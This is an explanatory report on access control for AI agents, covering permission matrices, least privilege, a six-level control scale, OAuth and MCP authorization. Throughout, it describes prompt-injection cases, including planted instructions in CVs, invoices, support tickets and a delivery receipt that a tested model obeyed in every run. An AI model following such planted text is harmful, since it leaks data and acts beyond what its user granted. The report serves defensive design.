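# Access control for AI agents: granting, negotiating and scoring permissions

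## What access control is and what AI agents change

Access control is the branch of computer security that determines who may do what to which resources. A resource is anything worth protecting, such as a file, an account, a machine or a sum of money. The rules apply to programs as well as people, because software acting for somebody makes most of the requests on a computer. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975), a tutorial whose vocabulary the field still uses, gives the example of an airline. A reservation clerk may make and cancel bookings for passengers whose names the clerk can supply. A boarding clerk may also print the passenger list. The airline may want to keep that list from reservation clerks so that a police request for it goes to the right level of management, and the computer system has to enforce that restriction.

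An AI agent is a language model that pursues a user's goal by calling tools in a loop, using each result to choose the next call. Suppose one such agent, a finance assistant, must read the quarter's ledger, write a summary and send it to one recipient, Alice. Its tools give it twelve capabilities, or kinds of operation. The accounting tool can read a ledger, post entries, delete entries and pay invoices. The document tool can create, open, share and delete files. The mail tool can send messages, read the inbox, delete messages and edit the address book. The task needs three of the twelve, one for each step: read a ledger, create a file and send a message.

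### The access matrix

A principal is a person, agent or service that can hold permissions and answer for their use. Lampson (1971), in *Protection*, set out the relation between those who have access and the things they have access to as a table. Each row stands for a party, each column for a thing to protect, and each cell lists what the party may do to the thing. Lampson's rows are "domains", the contexts in which programs run, but principals fit the same scheme. For the finance assistant and two people around it, the matrix might look like this:

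| Principal | Quarter's ledger | Summary | Outgoing mail | Bank account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accountant | read, post entries | open, edit | send to anyone | pay invoices |
| Finance assistant | read | create | send the summary to Alice | – |
| Alice | – | open | send to anyone | – |

Each entry is a permission, a rule that allows one operation on one resource, possibly under conditions. The assistant's mail permission has two conditions, one on the content and one on the addressee. A dash means no access, which applies without anyone writing a rule. Saltzer and Schroeder call this a fail-safe default and favor it because mistakes are easier to notice. A mistake in a rule that grants access tends to produce a refusal, which a legitimate user soon notices, whereas a mistake in a rule that forbids access tends to let people in and can go unnoticed because everything keeps working.

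In Lampson's matrix, some cells contain the right to edit other cells, so the owner of a file can give other parties access to it. This makes the matrix harder to reason about than one that never changed. Saltzer and Schroeder point out that to find out whether a user could read a file, one must also check whether the user may change the rules for that file, then whether the user may change who may change them, and so on. They thought that letting running programs request such changes made protection much more complex. An AI agent that asks for more access is one of these programs.

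### Who is asking, whether they may, and what stops them

Saltzer and Schroeder picture a wall around each protected object, with a door in it and a guard at the door. The guard must first establish who is asking. This is authentication, and it usually relies on a credential, which is a key, token or certificate that the guard accepts as proof. Authorization then determines whether that principal may do what it asks. For example, a mail service can verify that a message comes from the finance assistant and still have no rule about whether the assistant may write to Bob.

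The guard's job also has two parts. The glossary entry *PEP* from NIST, the US standards agency, distinguishes the policy decision point, which works out whether the rules allow a request, from the policy enforcement point, which carries out that decision. In the finance case, a central service might hold the matrix and decide whether to allow a call, while the accounting tool runs or refuses it. The decision doesn't protect the ledger if a request can reach it by another path that has no enforcement point.

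An agent's instructions are not an enforcement point either. Silverlock (2026) notes in *The Agent Access Model*, a design paper from the network company Cloudflare, that teams commonly tell an agent to keep away from production systems. Such instructions influence what the agent does but enforce nothing: "A boundary you can talk your way past is not a boundary." Cloudflare sells controls of the kind the paper recommends, which is a reason for some caution, but researchers from Google, several universities and other organisations make a similar point. In *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) observe that if a model acting as guard refused forbidden requests 99% of the time, attackers could exploit the remaining 1%.

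### Least privilege and complete mediation

Least privilege means that a principal should hold only "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job", as Saltzer and Schroeder put it. This limits the damage from an error and leaves investigators fewer programs to examine when someone misuses a privilege. The finance assistant would hold three capabilities instead of twelve, and those three would be limited to this quarter's ledger, one new file and one addressee.

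*SkillScope* (2026), a study of the reusable instruction packages that agents load as "skills", turns the principle into a test by removing an action and checking whether the agent still completes the task. If it does, the action was unnecessary. The result depends on the task as well as the action. For example, an assistant that only has to send a summary doesn't need to read the inbox, but it does if the summary has to include Alice's comments from last quarter.

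There is often no single "least" set of permissions for a task. Two sets can each be enough, with nothing to spare, while neither contains the other. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) examined the permission tables that Microsoft and Google publish and found such ties for 29.8 to 33.3% of tasks on Microsoft Graph, the programming interface to Microsoft's cloud services, and for 3.2% of Google's. The tied sets always allowed different operations. Ranking permissions by sensitivity mostly fails to break the tie. Microsoft's scale, for example, gives the same level to a grant that reaches 355 endpoints (addresses at which a service accepts requests) and to one that reaches 11. Somebody still has to choose, and the paper recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the grant.

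The companion principle, complete mediation, is that "every access to every object must be checked for authority." Saltzer and Schroeder extend it to start-up, recovery and maintenance. They are also skeptical of storing the result of a check for later use. If a system approves the assistant's access to the ledger on Monday and stores that approval, and the accountant withdraws the permission on Tuesday, the stored approval is wrong until it is updated.

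How people fill in the matrix has changed several times since. In *Access Control for Agentic AI*, Wei and Xiong (2026) count five generations: matrices and unforgeable tickets (1966–76); secrecy and integrity labels on data (1973–89); roles that follow job functions (1992–2001); attributes and conditions of use (2004–14); and "zero trust", which checks every request regardless of where in the network it originates, with delegated web tokens (2012–20). They argue that all five assume the requests come from code whose behaviour somebody has specified.

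### Requests that nobody wrote in advance

Wei and Xiong call an agent "a subject that writes its own program". A phone app does a fixed set of things, so its developer can list the permissions it needs, and an analyst can read the code to check whether the list is accurate. With an agent, Christodorescu and colleagues write, there is no app and no app developer, only a request in ordinary language. In their example, a user tells a browser agent to comment on issue 745 on GitLab, a site for software projects. Until the user typed that request, nobody could have known that the agent should be allowed to open that issue and write in its comment box, but touch nothing else in the user's session.

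The agent also chooses how to reach the goal, and that choice determines which permissions it needs. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, compare two plans for a report much like the finance assistant's. One processes the approved records locally. The other fetches a broader set of data and sends it to an outside analysis service. The second plan may need every permission it includes, so a tool that trims permissions to fit that plan would remove none, even though the local plan does the job with less disclosure. They state the requirement as *A*(π) ⊆ *G*, where *A*(π) is the set of permissions that plan π needs and *G* is the set available under the current grant, the part of the user's authority handed to the agent for the task. The agent should look for a good enough plan that meets this requirement before it asks anyone to enlarge *G*.

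An agent's plan can also change as it works. The finance assistant may learn only after opening the ledger that a figure it needs is in a different file. If its grant covers only the original plan, it can't open that file, but a grant broad enough for every possible discovery would hardly limit it. Christodorescu and colleagues face the same difficulty when their GitLab user follows up by asking for a summary of issue 745. Clearing the agent's memory before deriving new permissions is secure, but it discards what the agent has learned. Keeping the memory means that text strangers may have written is present when the new permissions are derived.

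Agents can also pass work to other agents, and a group of agents can exceed a limit that each of them obeys. In Zhou and Zhang's example, a user wants one item, but two agents are each allowed to buy one, so together they buy two. Complete mediation also gets harder, because one action by an agent can set off effects in several services, each with its own entry point.

### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is an attack in which a model follows instructions contained in text that the application treats as data. In the indirect form, the attacker has no access to the system but leaves the text where the model will read it. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (David C, 2025) gives the example of a recruiting tool that scores CVs, one of which contains a hidden line telling the model to approve the candidate. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, contrasts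 this with SQL injection, an older attack on databases. A database engine handles commands and data differently, so programmers can permanently separate the two. A language model only predicts the next token, or fragment of text, from everything before it. Training and marking can add a distinction between instructions and data, but the prediction process itself has none, and David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully fix this weakness.

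The review *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) points out that agents are more exposed than chatbots because they routinely read web pages, emails and records. The finance assistant's ledger may include descriptions copied from suppliers' invoices, and any of those could contain a sentence addressed to the assistant. The review cites a benchmark of 1,054 test cases in which attacks succeeded against an agent built on GPT-4 about one time in four. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so the figure is a poor guide to current models. The review's more durable finding is that the defences researchers have tried reduce the risk without removing it.

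Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) argue in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* that whether a flow of information is proper depends on context, and that an adversary can always construct a context in which a forbidden flow looks legitimate. A defender who tightens the norms to prevent this will also block legitimate flows. Designers can't simply forbid agents to act on what they read, because an agent has to follow a tool's documentation to use the tool. Christodorescu and colleagues give another example, in which an agent finds that its GitLab issue depends on another one and sensibly summarizes both.

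That argument covers what a model can be made to believe but leaves open what an enforcement point can refuse. Wei and Xiong build on this difference. They sort the text an agent reads by its source. A trusted directory that supplies Alice's address is evidence, which may settle a choice that the grant left open. An invoice with the words "also copy Bob" is data, which cannot change the grant. If the mail tool checks every addressee against a grant that names only Alice, it blocks the message to Bob even if the model fully believes the invoice. Wei and Xiong prove a general version of this under two demanding conditions, that every effect passes a check and that the system has a correct description of what each tool call can do. Even under these conditions, injected text can make the agent choose Bob if the accountant's grant allows both Alice and Bob, and it can spoil the summary that goes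 to Alice.

### The confused deputy

The underlying problem is older than language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler, a program that translates programmers' code, had permission to write to its own directory, where it kept a file of usage statistics. The company's billing records were in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one of them named the billing file. The operating system let the compiler overwrite the billing records because the compiler had permission to write to that directory.

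The compiler had authority from two sources, its own licence and the user who ran it, and could not specify which one it was using for a given write. A program in this position is called a confused deputy, because someone else can trick it into using its authority on their behalf. Hardy's solution was to give the compiler a token for each file that both identifies the file and permits writing to it, so that a user could no longer exploit the compiler's rights by supplying only a file name.

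The finance assistant is also a deputy, since it acts with the accountant's authority and reads text from suppliers. David C calls language models "inherently confusable", meaning that the classical cure doesn't work for them and designers can only make confusion rarer and less harmful. The same article quotes a rule of thumb that a model's privileges should drop to those of whichever party's text it is processing. If applied strictly, this rule would stop the assistant from emailing anyone about the ledger once it had read a supplier's line in it. That would be safe, but the assistant couldn't do its task, which is why it matters so much how narrowly the accountant can write the permission to send.

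### What an agent can do and what it may do

The tools an agent can call may differ from the actions someone has allowed it to take. In this report, permissions and grants record what people have allowed. Authority is everything a principal can reach and bring about, whether or not anyone meant to allow it.

*Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (2026) reports a case from regulated finance in which an agent ran identity checks on customers. The agent had broad service-account permissions because the firm's access system could not tie a credential to a single agent's task. An audit found no tool misuse, but it did find that the agent could invoke capabilities beyond what any individual case required, with no justification on file. The paper treats this as a breach of the deployer's obligations, even before any attack takes place.

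Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CreepScope*, split the distinction more finely, into the authority a step requires, the authority someone has granted, the authority the agent can reach and the authority it exercises. Suppose the accountant grants the finance assistant its three permissions but the credential it holds opens all three tools in full. At the first step the counts are:

| | Capabilities | Which |
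|---|---|---|
| Required now | 1 | read a ledger |
| Granted for the task | 3 | read a ledger, create a file, send a message |
| Reachable | 12 | everything the three tools offer |
| Exercised | 1 | read a ledger |

If an assistant has access to twelve capabilities but uses only three during a faultless quarter, its log will list three permitted calls. An assistant with access to only those three would leave the same log. The log doesn't show that the first assistant could have used any of the other nine, including paying invoices, at any step.

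## A scale from no control to negotiated access

Two assistants can leave identical logs even if their controls would have allowed them to do different things. The table below sorts those controls into six levels, from one where the agent can do whatever its environment allows to one where it can ask for more access, up to a limit that someone else has set and that no request can raise. The scale is this report's own and borrows from several published ones. No standards body has adopted it, and no study has tested whether deployments at higher levels suffer less harm, though there is evidence for some of the individual steps.

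| Level | What must be true | Evidence | Failure removed | Failure left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, no control | Nothing. The finance assistant can use any tool it can find. | A call without a credential succeeds. | None | Anyone who reaches the tools can use all of them. |
| 1, shared access | The assistant uses the accountant's login. | Calls without the login fail. | Strangers can't use the tools. | The assistant can pay invoices, and the log names the accountant. |
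| 2, fixed role | The assistant has its own identity and a standing list of permissions. | A test payment fails, and the log names the assistant. | Operations outside the role, and confusion over who acted | The assistant can read any ledger and write to anyone. |
| 3, task-scoped access | The permissions cover this quarter's ledger, one new file and a message to Alice. | A test message to Bob fails. | Other ledgers and other addressees | The permissions still work after the summary has gone out. |
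| 4, time-bound and state-aware access | The tools check each call against current conditions. Permissions expire after use, and the accountant can revoke them. | A second message to Alice fails, as does any call after revocation. | Leftover and outdated permissions | If a figure is in another file, the assistant is stuck. |
| 5, negotiated access within constraints | Level 4 holds, and the assistant can ask for changes below a fixed ceiling. | Each request has a recorded decision and expiry, and a request above the ceiling fails even if the accountant approves it. | The dead end | Someone may approve a bad request, and harm can still occur below the ceiling. |

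Most of the evidence for an assistant's position on the scale consists of refusals, because an unenforced rule doesn't change that position. Teams usually test that permitted calls work but rarely test that forbidden ones fail, according to *RBAC per MCP tool*, part of software vendor VirtusLab's maturity matrix for engineering teams.

### From no control to a fixed role

Level 0 is common. Wei and Xiong cite a 2026 measurement of 7,973 live servers that offer tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools. Of these, 40.55% exposed their tools without any authentication. Some may offer only public information, so little is at stake for them. But servers that require a login can still be insecure. In the same study, all 119 tested servers that used OAuth, the usual web standard for delegated access, had at least one authentication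 flaw.

VirtusLab describes a similar failure one layer up, in LiteLLM, a gateway between agents and their tools. Older versions accepted any token as proof of full authorization, so any roles or per-tool rules that operators configured had no effect. Such a deployment is at Level 0 on this scale.

At Level 1 the agent uses a person's access. VirtusLab's *Agent has access to everything or nothing* describes two outcomes in software teams. Either the coding agent can read every file and run every command that the developer can, or a worried security team restricts it until it can do little more than complete lines of code. VirtusLab argues that teams are left with these two settings because they cannot write narrower permissions, and most teams pick "everything" because it makes the agent useful at once.

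A fixed role gives the agent its own name and list of permissions. In VirtusLab's examples, a planning agent may create tickets but not close them, and a release agent may deploy software to a test environment but not to production. These permissions depend on the agent's job, so an agent running on a senior engineer's laptop doesn't inherit the engineer's administrator rights.

Roles can still give an agent more access than its task needs. *Governing AI Agent Identities* (Borah, 2026), an article from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, describes a support agent that reads a customer's ticket. The ticket contains a hidden instruction to look up a different customer and include the details in the reply. The agent complies, and every check passes because its token comes from an existing role that covers the whole customer table. Nobody has narrowed it to the one lookup the agent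 needs.

### From a role to a task

*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) estimates the benefit of that narrowing. It uses descriptions of 600 tasks, each labelled with the permissions it needs from a set of fifteen, at a fictional company with six departments. Noyan weights each permission from one to three points by risk, so an agent with all fifteen scores 31 points.

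On 100 test tasks, limiting agents to their department's role removed 27.9% of the exposure points they had with all-permission access. Adding a small language model that read the task description and predicted the necessary permissions raised the reduction to 84.4%. All-permission access is an easy baseline to beat, but the predictor also removed 78.3% of the exposure that remained with the role alone.

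However, 23% of tasks lost at least one permission they needed. The exposure score counts these wrongful removals as gains, and a system that refused everything would score 100%, so the two figures have to be read together. Noyan had set targets of fewer than 10% of tasks losing a needed permission and at least 90% precision in the permissions the model granted. No configuration met both.

Noyan's permissions are also coarser than Level 3 requires. A single permission covers reading the whole database, regardless of which table the task needs, and it accounted for one in four cases in which the model granted too much. A rule that limits access to this quarter's ledger would avoid many such errors, but a person or a system would have to write that rule.

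### From a task to a single use

Level 4 adds expiry, revocation and a check of current conditions. Yu and colleagues propose a way to count what expiry contributes. At each step, they count the capabilities that the agent can reach but doesn't need at that moment, and then add up the counts:

exposure = Σₜ |Aₜ \ Pₜ|

Here Aₜ is the set of capabilities within reach at step t, and Pₜ is the set that the step needs. The finance assistant's task has three steps, each needing one capability. Suppose its Level 2 role contains six: read a ledger; create, open and share files; send messages; and read the inbox. The counts are then:

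| Arrangement | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Total | Still usable afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1, all three tools | 11 | 11 | 11 | 33 | 12 |
| Level 2, role with six capabilities | 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 | 6 |
| Level 3, three capabilities from the start | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 3 |
| Each capability granted when first needed, never withdrawn | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Level 4, one capability at a time | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

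This measure doesn't reflect limits within a capability. For example, restricting mail to Alice leaves the Level 3 total at 6, although it may be the most useful restriction.

Across twelve scripted workflows of four to seven steps, Yu and colleagues found average totals of 117.33 for full access, 26 for task-wide permissions, 13 for permissions granted when first needed, and zero for permissions that expired after each step. The zero follows from the experiment's design, because the researchers told the system exactly what each step needed. A real system has to work that out and will sometimes get it wrong.

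They also ran a small experiment with Qwen2 7B, an old and weak model by current standards. The model had to read, draft, send and archive a message. After it sent the message, it received a planted delivery receipt containing an instruction to send another message to an outsider. The model tried to do so in all twelve runs that contained the receipt. The attempt succeeded in the nine runs where the permission to send had persisted and failed in the three where the permission had expired. The model completed its assigned task every time.

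The experiment probably overstates what expiry adds to a well-written grant. The software checked which capability the model used but not whom the message was for, so a Level 3 rule naming the addressee would also have stopped the message to the outsider. Expiry would stop an unwanted second message to Alice, which that rule would allow.

### Why negotiation comes last

The levels are cumulative, so a deployment reaches a level only if it also meets the requirements of every level below it. For example, an assistant whose permissions are specific to the task but never expire is at Level 3, not Level 5, even if it can ask for more access.

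The fourth row of the exposure table shows why. An agent that gains each capability when it first needs it, and never loses any, starts with fewer capabilities than an agent that holds everything from the beginning, but ends with the same number. In the twelve workflows, both arrangements left an average of 5.5 capabilities usable after the work was done. Negotiation without expiry works the same way, except that the agent isn't limited to a list someone drew up beforehand. If the finance assistant asks for a second ledger in January, permission to share files in February and access to the inbox in March, by April it holds every permission anyone approved, even though each approval was reasonable at the time.

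*How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a survey of 21 papers and open-source systems, found that few let users edit or revoke permissions they had already given. Most of the five commercial agents it examined did, so requiring these controls isn't unrealistic.

A role is still useful in a deployment with task-scoped access because it doesn't depend on the task description. The task predictor reads that description, which an attacker may have influenced, and a misleading one can make it grant too much. The role still limits access when that happens. Noyan's test does give a reason not to make the lower levels compulsory, since the role added almost nothing once the predictor was running. It raised the share of exposure removed from 84.2% to 84.4%, and even that gain came from two tasks that needed the permission the role took away.

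Because the levels are cumulative, a team that issues hourly tokens for a shared administrator account still gets Level 1. That seems right, though it can feel harsh to a team that has put work into expiry. An hour is enough time for an agent using that account to pay every invoice in the system.

### A level for each agent and each class of resource

The finance assistant can have a different level for each tool it uses. Its accounting tool might support expiring permissions for individual ledgers (Level 4), while its document tool might offer only a fixed role (Level 2) and its mail tool might accept only the accountant's own login (Level 1). The average, 2.3, matches none of the tools and hides the low level of the mail tool, through which anything the assistant reads in the ledger can leave the company. The section on scoring therefore keeps the three levels separate.

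Borah gives similar advice about organizations. If a company has mature controls on its employees' accounts but none on its agents, its average score will look reassuring and hide the lack of controls on agents.

### More control or more room

Each step from Level 0 to Level 4 restricts the agent further, while Level 5 restores some flexibility. Control strength and agent flexibility are different quantities, so a single number can't rank deployments on both. For example, a Level 5 assistant with a high permission ceiling and an inattentive approver may be more dangerous than a Level 4 assistant with narrow permissions.

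The right target therefore depends on the work. Level 2 is enough for an agent that copies published exchange rates into a report each morning. The agent always reads the same public page and writes to the same file, so setting its permissions for each run would produce the same list, and it has nothing to negotiate about.

Read-only access can still cause harm. *Enhancing the Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix* (Huang, 2025) describes a fraud-detection agent that analyses millions of transactions a day and can only flag them for people to review. An attacker who took over the agent could still extract customer data on a large scale. Huang recommends a limit of 100,000 queries an hour and an alert when one session touches more than 50,000 customer records. Those controls depend on what the agent has already done, so this read-only agent needs part of Level 4 for customer records.

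Some deployers will want to rule out Level 5. *Decentralized Granular Access Control for Agentic AI Systems in Critical Infrastructure* (2026) describes a system in which agents cannot start a request that needs several people's approval, on the grounds that "non-deterministic actors should never be able to self-authorize high-risk operations". Strictly speaking, an agent that asks is not authorizing itself, because someone else decides. But the ban is reasonable where a mistaken approval could damage physical equipment, because a request can still carry an attacker's argument to the approver.

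### How published scales differ

Borah's scale is the most similar to this one, and it is also cumulative. Its five stages are Untracked, Discovered, Contextualized, Right-sized and Governed. The first three mostly concern whether an organization has a list of its agents, and then whether it knows who owns each one and what each can reach. Borah concedes that moving from the first stage to the second "buys visibility and no control". An agent could reach the third stage while still using the accountant's login, which is Level 1 here. The fourth stage adds both least privilege and expiring access. The fifth automates them for every new agent. It has no counterpart here because it measures coverage across the organization, while this scale rates single pairings.

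Borah works for Akto, a company that sells agent security, and the article gives no data on how organizations at each stage have fared. It still usefully warns that companies often claim to be at the fourth stage because they have moved their credentials into a secure vault. Storing a credential in a vault doesn't limit what an agent that holds it can do.

The adoption model in *State of Agentic AI Security and Governance 2.01*, from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), has two axes. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* (2026), one axis is the kind of agent, from AT0 (tools that employees adopt without approval) to AT5 (agents that the organization builds itself). The other is the maturity of governance, from 0, where nobody recognizes the specific risks of agents, to 3, where monitoring is continuous and software enforces the policies. The model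 marks some combinations red, and organizations in them should either add controls or reduce the agent's permissions and autonomy.

The tiers measure how access is controlled, not how much access an agent has. An unapproved tool at AT0 may have an employee's full login, while a custom agent at AT5 may be able to read only one file. Under the model, an organization can also reduce what an agent does until the existing controls are adequate, an option that tiered scales tend to obscure.

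VirtusLab's matrix is the closest to this scale in method. It covers sixteen areas of engineering practice and lists, for each level, what a team must have and how an outsider could check. Its all-or-nothing level corresponds roughly to Levels 0 and 1 here, and its role-based control of individual tools corresponds roughly to Level 2. Like OWASP's model, it grades a team's practices, whereas this scale grades one agent's access to one class of resource.

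Other scales measure how independently an agent acts. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) defines its levels by how much accountability an organization will accept for the agent's actions. In *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), the levels run from A0, where the agent only observes, to A4, where it can delegate limited authority to other agents. At A2, it acts only after a person approves.

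Independence and access can vary separately. If the finance assistant waits for the accountant's approval before each message, it is at A2, whether it sends the messages through the accountant's full login (Level 1) or through a permission that works once (Level 4).

*The Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix*, from Amazon's cloud division AWS, draws the same distinction. It defines "agency" as what a system may do and "autonomy" as how freely it may act without people, and notes that an agent can have much of one and little of the other. Yet its four scopes raise both together, from none to full. For the top scope, it lists "self-adjusting boundaries" among the controls, whereas Level 5 requires a boundary that stays fixed while the agent negotiates within it.

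Huang objects that the AWS scale doesn't clearly distinguish an agent that can only read but works entirely on its own from one that can write but needs approval each time. He proposes a grid with three kinds of data access (read, write, or both) and three degrees of independence. Separating access from independence is sound, and is one reason the scale here leaves independence out. Huang also ranks each axis from one to three and multiplies the ranks to get a risk score. This works less well, because ranks only give an order and their product doesn't measure the amount of risk. The fraud-detection agent, read-only but highly independent, scores 1 × 3 = 3, and an agent that writes only with approval scores 2 × 1 = 2, yet Huang's own discussion calls the fraud-detection agent inherently lower in risk.

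### Cloudflare's case for smaller capabilities

The most serious alternative to Level 5 is Cloudflare's Agent Access Model. Silverlock observes that much current work tries to make each access decision smarter, and proposes narrowing the agent's capability instead, so there is less to decide. A task's scope under this model is "not negotiated by the agent at runtime".

A person writes a template for a type of task. When a run begins, the system takes the permissions in the template, keeps only those that the initiating person and the agent service both hold, and then applies the resource owner's policy. The result is the most access the agent can request during that run. Certain events, such as reading protected data, remove permissions for the rest of the run, a mechanism Silverlock calls the Trust Ratchet. Nobody can reverse this during the run, so work that needs broader access has to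 start again as a new task.

Silverlock's example closely resembles the finance assistant. Each night an agent fetches a report from a payment processor, compares it with two ledgers and posts a short summary to the finance team. It is also allowed to open support cases with the processor. When the report arrives, the system closes the connections to the processor and its support desk before showing the report to the model. The agent then reads a ledger entry in which someone has planted an instruction to attach the full account history to a support case. It tries to do so, but the call fails because the connection is closed, even though the original grant allowed support cases. The summary can't carry the history either, because its format has room only for a status and some totals.

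This is a strict form of Level 4 on the scale, and it deliberately goes no further. It has a clear advantage over negotiation, because an attacker gains nothing by persuading the agent that it needs more access if the agent can't request it. Approvers also see fewer requests. They can still approve a risky action already within the ceiling, but they can't raise the ceiling during a run.

The ceiling can block work that nobody foresaw. If the finance assistant needs a figure from a second file outside its ceiling, it can't get access during that run, and someone has to authorize a new task. Silverlock's solution is to study refused calls and unused permissions after each run and propose changes to the template for future runs. This suits a job that repeats every night but does little for a one-time request. In Noyan's result, nearly a quarter of tasks were missing something they needed, which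 suggests that such gaps are common when software predicts permissions from a task description. A person who has refined a template over fifty runs should do much better.

Silverlock presents a design and a worked example but no trial, and it names several limits. The model doesn't stop leaks through an approved destination that an attacker controls, and a ratchet with broad rules will block harmless actions along with harmful ones. Silverlock also leaves open what a shared agent may tell Bob after reading something that only Alice is allowed to see.

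For a recurring job that touches sensitive records, Cloudflare's approach seems better. Negotiation is more useful when tasks are new and a refusal would have serious consequences. A deployment could try to combine the two by letting the agent negotiate until it reads protected data, after which its access could only be narrowed. This would be of limited help to the finance assistant, which has to read the protected ledger to find out that it needs the second file.

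## Establish who the agent is and for whom it acts

Every level above Level 1 requires a service to tell an agent's requests from a person's. The finance assistant works for the accountant, so each of its requests involves two principals. Its credential may identify the accountant, the assistant or both.

### One name or two

In the simplest arrangement, Level 1, the assistant logs in as the accountant, so the log records only the accountant's name. The confused-deputy problem is also worst at this level, because an attacker who plants an instruction in an invoice can get the assistant to use any of the accountant's permissions. NIST warns that sharing credentials "creates accountability gaps", particularly in sectors such as finance and health, where nobody should be able to deny a transaction afterwards.

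Giving the assistant its own credential only partly fixes the log, which now names the assistant but not the person who asked. If several people use the same assistant, it can also do things for them that they aren't allowed to do themselves, like Hardy's compiler, which wrote to files that its users could not touch. For example, an intern who isn't allowed to see the payroll ledger could ask the assistant for the payroll total. The accounting tool checks only the assistant's role, which covers payroll, so the intern gets the figure.

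When a credential names both the user and the agent, the tool can require that both have permission for an action. If the agent may access payroll but the intern using it may not, the request fails, and the log shows that the agent was acting for the intern.

| Credential | Log entry for a wrong payment | What planted text can use |
|---|---|---|
| The accountant's | accountant | everything the accountant may do |
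| The assistant's own | assistant | the assistant's whole role |
| One naming both | assistant, for the accountant | only what both may do |

Even the third arrangement can't show what prompted a request. If text in an invoice causes the assistant to email Bob while it is working for the accountant, the request still correctly names the assistant and the accountant.

Some agents, such as one that runs every night on a timer, have no user. The second name is then the organization or system that operates the agent.

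### Proposals for a credential that names both

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, January 2025) proposed a general form of the third arrangement. A service should be able to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific person, and that the person has given it the permissions it is using. The person issues a signed credential containing the agent's identity and properties, its permissions and their limits, and information about the person. The design extends OAuth and OpenID Connect, a related standard for logging in, so services could keep much of what they already run.

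The credential can also state what the agent can't do. In one of the paper's examples, a physician's agent logs in to a telemedicine portal with ordinary credentials. The portal treats the agent as if it had a physician's abilities and opens every record, including a video assessment that the text-only agent can't process. The agent writes its diagnosis without the video and adds a standard caveat, which the physician overlooks. If the credential had listed the limitation, the portal could have asked a person to review the video. This only works if the description is accurate. A signature shows that nobody has altered the description, but the issuer may have made a mistake when writing it.

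NIST is working on the same problem in its February concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), which asks how an organization might identify its agents and what metadata is essential. According to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*, the project would make each action traceable to the agent that performed it and then to the human who delegated the permissions. It would adapt existing standards instead of inventing new ones.

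On 27 October 2026, NIST published *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth and colleagues, 2026), the second post in a blog series on agent identity. NIST broadly holds that agents need their own identifiers, credentials and entitlements, tied to the identity of the user or system operating them. Neither the concept paper nor the blog series is a binding standard.

### An OAuth grant, step by step

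OAuth already does much of this. It lets the accountant give the assistant limited access to a service without handing over a password. In *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization*, Dissanayaka (2026) traces one such grant from the first refused request to the successful call, and the finance assistant's grant would follow the same steps. It would involve the accountant, the assistant (the "client"), the accounting tool (the "resource server") and an authorization server, which issues tokens.

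1. Discovery. The assistant asks for the ledger without a token. The accounting tool refuses and points to a document that lists the authorization servers it trusts. The assistant chooses one and looks up where to send its requests.
2. Consent. The assistant generates a long random string *v* and computes *c* = SHA-256(*v*), a fingerprint that nobody can feasibly turn back into *v*. It then opens the authorization server's page in the accountant's browser. The request contains *c*, the assistant's identifier, the address of the accounting tool and a scope, which is the set of operations it wants, here reading ledgers. The accountant logs in on that page and approves, so the assistant never sees the password.
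3. Token. The authorization server sends a one-time code back through the browser. The assistant returns the code along with *v*. The server checks that SHA-256(*v*) equals *c* and issues an access token. A thief who intercepted only the code couldn't use it.
4. Audience restriction. The token specifies the accounting tool as its audience, meaning the one place that should accept it. The mail tool must refuse it, even though it is genuine and still valid.
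5. Call. The assistant repeats its first request with the token attached. The tool checks the token's issuer, audience, expiry and scope, then returns the ledger. It makes the same checks on every later call.

The random string in steps 2 and 3 is part of a technique called PKCE. It matters for agents that run on a user's own computer, where a program can't reliably keep a permanent secret.

The assistant needs separate tokens for the document and mail tools. Each token comes from a grant that involved both the accountant and the assistant, so the tools' developers can choose to log both names.

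OAuth can do all this correctly and still fail to enforce the limits the accountant intended. Wei and Xiong describe how "send summary *S* to Alice" turns into a credential that allows sending mail, and then into a check that the token is valid. Every check succeeds, but none restricts the mail to *S* or to Alice. Likewise, a scope for reading ledgers may allow access to every ledger, which leaves the assistant at Level 2.

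The timing of consent is another weakness. Dissanayaka points out that OAuth records consent once, when the user grants access, and the agent may then make hundreds of calls the user never anticipated.

### How MCP uses OAuth

The first version of MCP, in November 2024, didn't require remote servers to authenticate anyone. MCP added OAuth in March 2025 and mandatory audience checks in June, according to the timeline in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026).

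The Model Context Protocol's official *Authorization* specification still makes authorization optional in its 28 July 2026 version. Its OAuth rules are for servers reached over the web. A server that runs on the user's computer takes credentials from its environment instead, so the agent's access depends on which credentials someone has left there.

Much of the flow above is compulsory for web servers that do adopt the rules. The client must name the server it will use in both the consent request and the token request. The server must reject any token that wasn't issued for it, and it must not pass the client's token to another service. If the accounting tool keeps its ledgers with a storage company, for example, it must get a separate token for that company. Otherwise, every service along the way would hold a credential it could use elsewhere.

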